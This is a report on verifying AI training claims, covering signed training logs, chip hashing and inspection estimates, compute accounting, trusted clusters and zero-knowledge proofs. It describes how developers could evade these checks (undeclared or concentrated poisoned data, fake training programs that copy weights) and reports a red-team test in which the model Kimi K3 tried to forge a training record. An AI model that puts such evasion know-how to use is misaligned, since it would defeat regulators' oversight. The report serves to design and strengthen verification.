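The gap matters more for the models of 2026 than it did for GPT-2, which was not trained with reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the larger of its two language models cost $2.6 million. That model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during that stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning, rather than on the earlier training on text, rose from about 20%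 for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are small, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

An auditor could verify every document in the first stage of training and still not know whether the model was later trained to write exploits. This is a serious gap when a developer claims that its model never trained on exploit code.

### Recording every update

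Liu and Sharma respond to the weakness on additions by recording training as it happens. For every update, software on the trainer's own machine makes an entry containing a fingerprint of the weights before the update, a hash of the data batch and a fingerprint of the weights afterward. The software signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry without breaking the chain. The weights at the end of one entry must also match those at the start of the next, which rules out undeclared training between entries.

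The trainer could still cheat within an entry by using data other than the declared batch. To catch this, the software repeats about 1% of the updates and compares the results. It records the fingerprints before deciding whether to repeat an update, so the trainer cannot behave honestly only for the updates that will be checked.

The software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result to make a fingerprint, because saving all the weights after every update would be far too slow. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights in a row of the table always alters this fingerprint. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact must therefore affect many weights, which gives the software a better chance of finding it when it repeats an update and inspects one weight at random.

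If repeating an altered update always exposes it, the probability of catching a trainer who altered $k$ updates is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^k$$

An auditor who repeats a random 1% of the updates has a 1% chance of catching a single altered update, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. (Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee, because they allow for a trainer who designs each change to leave the fingerprint intact.) Suppose a prover added undeclared data to every update in one 1,000-step segment of the GPT-2 run. Retraining two of the 18 segments at random would include that segment 11% of the time, whereas repeating 1% of the updates would miss the addition less than once in 10,000 runs.

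Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When they substituted, added or removed as much data as earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected the change almost every time. However, they spread the changes evenly over the training run, which gives the checks the most chances to find one. The same data concentrated in a few updates would be much harder to detect.

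They also report that their system detects additions far more reliably than the 2023 method. However, they describe that method as a statistical check based on memorization and do not mention segment retraining as part of their baseline. Choi and colleagues had already shown that memorization tests miss additions, and used weight changes and retraining to find them instead. The experiment confirms that weakness but does not show how the new system compares with the complete 2023 audit.

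Because the software records each batch as the trainer uses it, nobody has to know the data in advance. In principle this suits reinforcement learning, although Liu and Sharma tested only ordinary language-model training. The software also stores a hash of every window of a fixed number of tokens, so a verifier can look up whether a passage at least that long appears word for word in the declared data, but not whether a reworded copy does.

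All of this depends on the recording software, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot extract the software's code, imitate it or change it without spoiling the record. They protect the software with white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately scrambled code. They call this a reasonable engineering compromise and do not claim it is fully secure. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the white-box cryptography, but would be slower.

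The researchers tested this assumption only briefly. They gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. There was no professional security audit, and a well-funded developer or a government could spend months on the same task.

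## Use by regulators and in agreements between states

A developer that passes every test in the 2023 protocol has shown how it trained one model, but it may have trained another in secret. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and compare their protocol to the inspections under New START, a treaty that let the United States and Russia examine each other's existing nuclear launchers. They contrast the protocol with monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks uranium enrichment and can therefore notice a weapons program while it is under way.

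In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker found that the strongest arms-control verification systems had no known major failures, while some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. The most notable was the IAEA's earlier system, which focused on the facilities that countries declared. In the 1980s, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons program while inspectors visited its declared sites. A regulator who audits only declared models could likewise miss violations involving undeclared ones.

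### Finding undeclared models

Shavit proposed a way to close this gap in March 2023, in the plan that first called for verified training transcripts. Training a large model takes many specialized chips, each holding part of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would pause the chip, copy those weights to the data center's storage and record their hash. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

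Inspectors would later choose chips at random and examine them at the data center or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the operator would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights, and the verifier would test the transcript. Inspectors cannot tell from one chip's share of the weights how large the whole training run was, so the operator would need to keep transcripts of small runs too.

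All this requires a reliable list of who owns which chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit suggests that an international group of governments monitor their output and follow each chip to its final owner.

The number of inspections depends on how many chips a forbidden run would use. Suppose it uses $n$ of the world's $C$ chips for $T$ days, and each chip records $f$ hashes per day on average. If inspectors check chips once in that period, the number they must sample to have a probability $p$ of finding the run is

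$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{n}{C}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

Here $n/C$ is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part, and $1 - e^{-fT}$ is the chance that such a chip recorded at least one hash.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect a training run of about $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and one hash every ten days. The run would then occupy about 1,270 chips for 30 days. To have a 90% chance of detecting it within a month of its end, inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

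Strictly, these figures apply to a developer who exceeds a limit of $10^{25}$ operations by another $10^{25}$, since hashes from the permitted part of the run don't show a violation. They also date from 2023. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but a later estimate puts Nvidia's shipments of data center chips at nearly 4 million in 2023 alone. The number of inspections needed is proportional to the world's total computing power and inversely proportional to the size of the run. Thirty million chips of the same speed would therefore require about 700 inspectors, while catching a run of $10^{26}$ operations among the original 10 million chips would require about 23.

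Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these programs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the operator allowed inspectors to monitor.

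Power meters and recorders on network cables might help a verifier, because engineers could add them to existing data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use them for compute accounting. The verifier adds up the declared work it has confirmed, partly by checking transcripts, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If little computing time is left over, the chips could not have carried out a large secret run.

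This creates a new reason to lie about training data. A developer that claims to have trained on twice as much data as it did can use half of the declared computing time for a secret model, so tests for data subtraction matter here. Honest inefficiency also makes the accounting harder, because a cheater could hide other work in the margin allowed for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a declared run of $10^{25}$ operations that actually took $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.

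### Checking secret data

Under the 2023 protocol, the developer gives the verifier its data, weights and code. Few companies would want to hand these to a regulator, and rival governments would be even more reluctant to share them with each other. Scher and Thiergart think this information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

Shavit's remedy is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The prover first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The prover later loads the transcript into the cluster, which confirms that the files match the hashes, runs the tests and reports whether the transcript passed. The cluster can also run programs that check whether the rules were followed, for example by searching the data for exploit code.

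The verifier can do part of the audit without the cluster, because recomputing the seed requires only the hashes of the documents and the number the prover chose. Choi and colleagues suggest combining the hashes in a tree, which would let the prover reveal one document and prove it belongs to the dataset while keeping the others secret.

Computers that two rivals both trust are difficult to build. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the chips, so that the prover can't rig the tests. The prover would control the surrounding room, supervise the operators and limit how much information leaves. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. Even then, the verifier would depend on the program that searches the data. Inspectors couldn't read the documents themselves, so they would miss any exploit code that a developer had disguised well enough to fool the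 program.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could keep everything on its own machines, but cost is the obstacle. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate from Baker and colleagues that such proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Earlier systems also convert the calculation into a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips don't use, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

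Peigné and colleagues argue that the prover can avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the work. Their proposed system would run as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's design.
2. During training, its computers hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a separate device hashes the data that passes between machines.
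3. The auditor picks a step. The developer repeats it and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

The separate device matters because a developer that produced all the hashes itself could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. For a model with 405 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips must be made to give exactly the same result every time.

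This figure can't be compared directly with the 500,000-fold estimate, because it covers only the extra work during training, not the work of making the proofs. No one has measured it on a complete system. Peigné and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, and list 13 open problems.

Their design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, are mixture-of-experts models. Undeclared data in only a few training steps could also escape notice, as with the random checks in Liu and Sharma's system.

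A commitment to a dataset shows only that the developer did not change the dataset later. To show that the dataset contained no exploit code, the developer would also have to prove that every document had passed a suitable filter. Peigné and colleagues include proofs of this kind among those that a verification system should support. The proof would not rule out exploit code that the filter missed, and the trusted cluster has the same weakness.

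### Repeating training without the same chips

To retrain a segment, the verifier needs hardware that can approximately reproduce the prover's results. The verifier may be unable to get such hardware if the prover used expensive or proprietary chips. Using different chips also forces the verifier to accept larger differences between its results and the prover's, which Su and colleagues showed a cheater can exploit.

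Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could do most of the retraining itself. Suppose the verifier is suspicious of a 1,000-step segment. It asks the prover to repeat the segment and save a checkpoint every 100 steps, then runs the usual tests on the ten shorter segments. It picks one and asks for a checkpoint every ten steps within it. The verifier then has to repeat only ten steps on its own hardware.

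Choi and colleagues have not tested this idea. It seems weakest against data addition, because the verifier would rely on the memorization and weight-change tests for the other 990 steps, and a small addition could pass both.

Baker and colleagues propose that the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's chips. The verifier could also emulate the prover's chips in software, but one expert they interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000-fold, which would limit this to very small samples. Buying the same chips as the prover is simpler, though a hostile manufacturer could have built in a hidden flaw that helps false records pass. To save money, the verifier could buy a copy of just one small unit of the prover's cluster.

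Shavit notes that developers would accept an audit that adds 1% to their computing bill much more readily than one that adds 20%, and that very strict verification can make countries less likely to comply with an arms-control agreement.

### How soon could governments use it?

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce various forms of verification. They rated feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if some invention was necessary but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

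| Mechanism | What it would do | Feasibility and time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | Keep the records needed for later checks | High, under 1 year |
| Partial retraining in a trusted data center | Confirm that a declared run took place | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Compute accounting | Show that too little computing time remains for a secret run | Medium, under 1 year |
| Secure devices that monitor or restrict chips | Detect or prevent forbidden uses | Medium, 2–5 years |
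| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Stop the groups from training a large model together | High, under 1 year |

These estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them. The estimates suggest that companies could start keeping transcripts almost immediately, but that a way of checking them that rival states would trust would take much longer to develop.

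Baker and colleagues treat partial retraining as one component of a larger system and note that the 2023 defenses have had only limited testing. They also describe an attack that Choi and colleagues did not explicitly address, in which a prover submits a "training" program that copies finished weights out of the data file and does no learning. Anyone who reran the program would get the reported result. The random starting weights, random data order and memorization tests might defeat this attack, but the verifier may also have to inspect the code.

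Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work could begin sooner, although their effectiveness is uncertain. These methods could also reveal an undeclared model, which no check of a transcript can do. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk.

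Other recent work prioritizes different problems. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research describes three technical papers on verifying how states use chips, which cover detecting training without reading everything on a chip, monitoring the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and exactly reproducing a model's answers. As summarized, none covers how to check what data a model learned from. In a discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recommends verifying how models are run first, and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

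### Current rules on training data

Some laws already require developers to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Act's preamble says the EU's AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing each work in the data for copyright compliance. The European Commission may ask for documents and for access to a model, including its source code, but the Act does not require anyone to check the summary against the data.

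The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Peigné and colleagues point out that enforcing this threshold relies on developers' own reports.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets online. The summary must include, among other things, where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law does not require an independent audit of these statements.

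An outside auditor could check these summaries if a developer hired one and gave it access to the data. But the auditor could not apply the full 2023 protocol to most existing models, because developers don't normally derive the starting weights and data order from the dataset. Developers could do this for their next models with little extra effort. They could also publish hashes of their training transcripts, as Shavit recommended in 2023, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed them.
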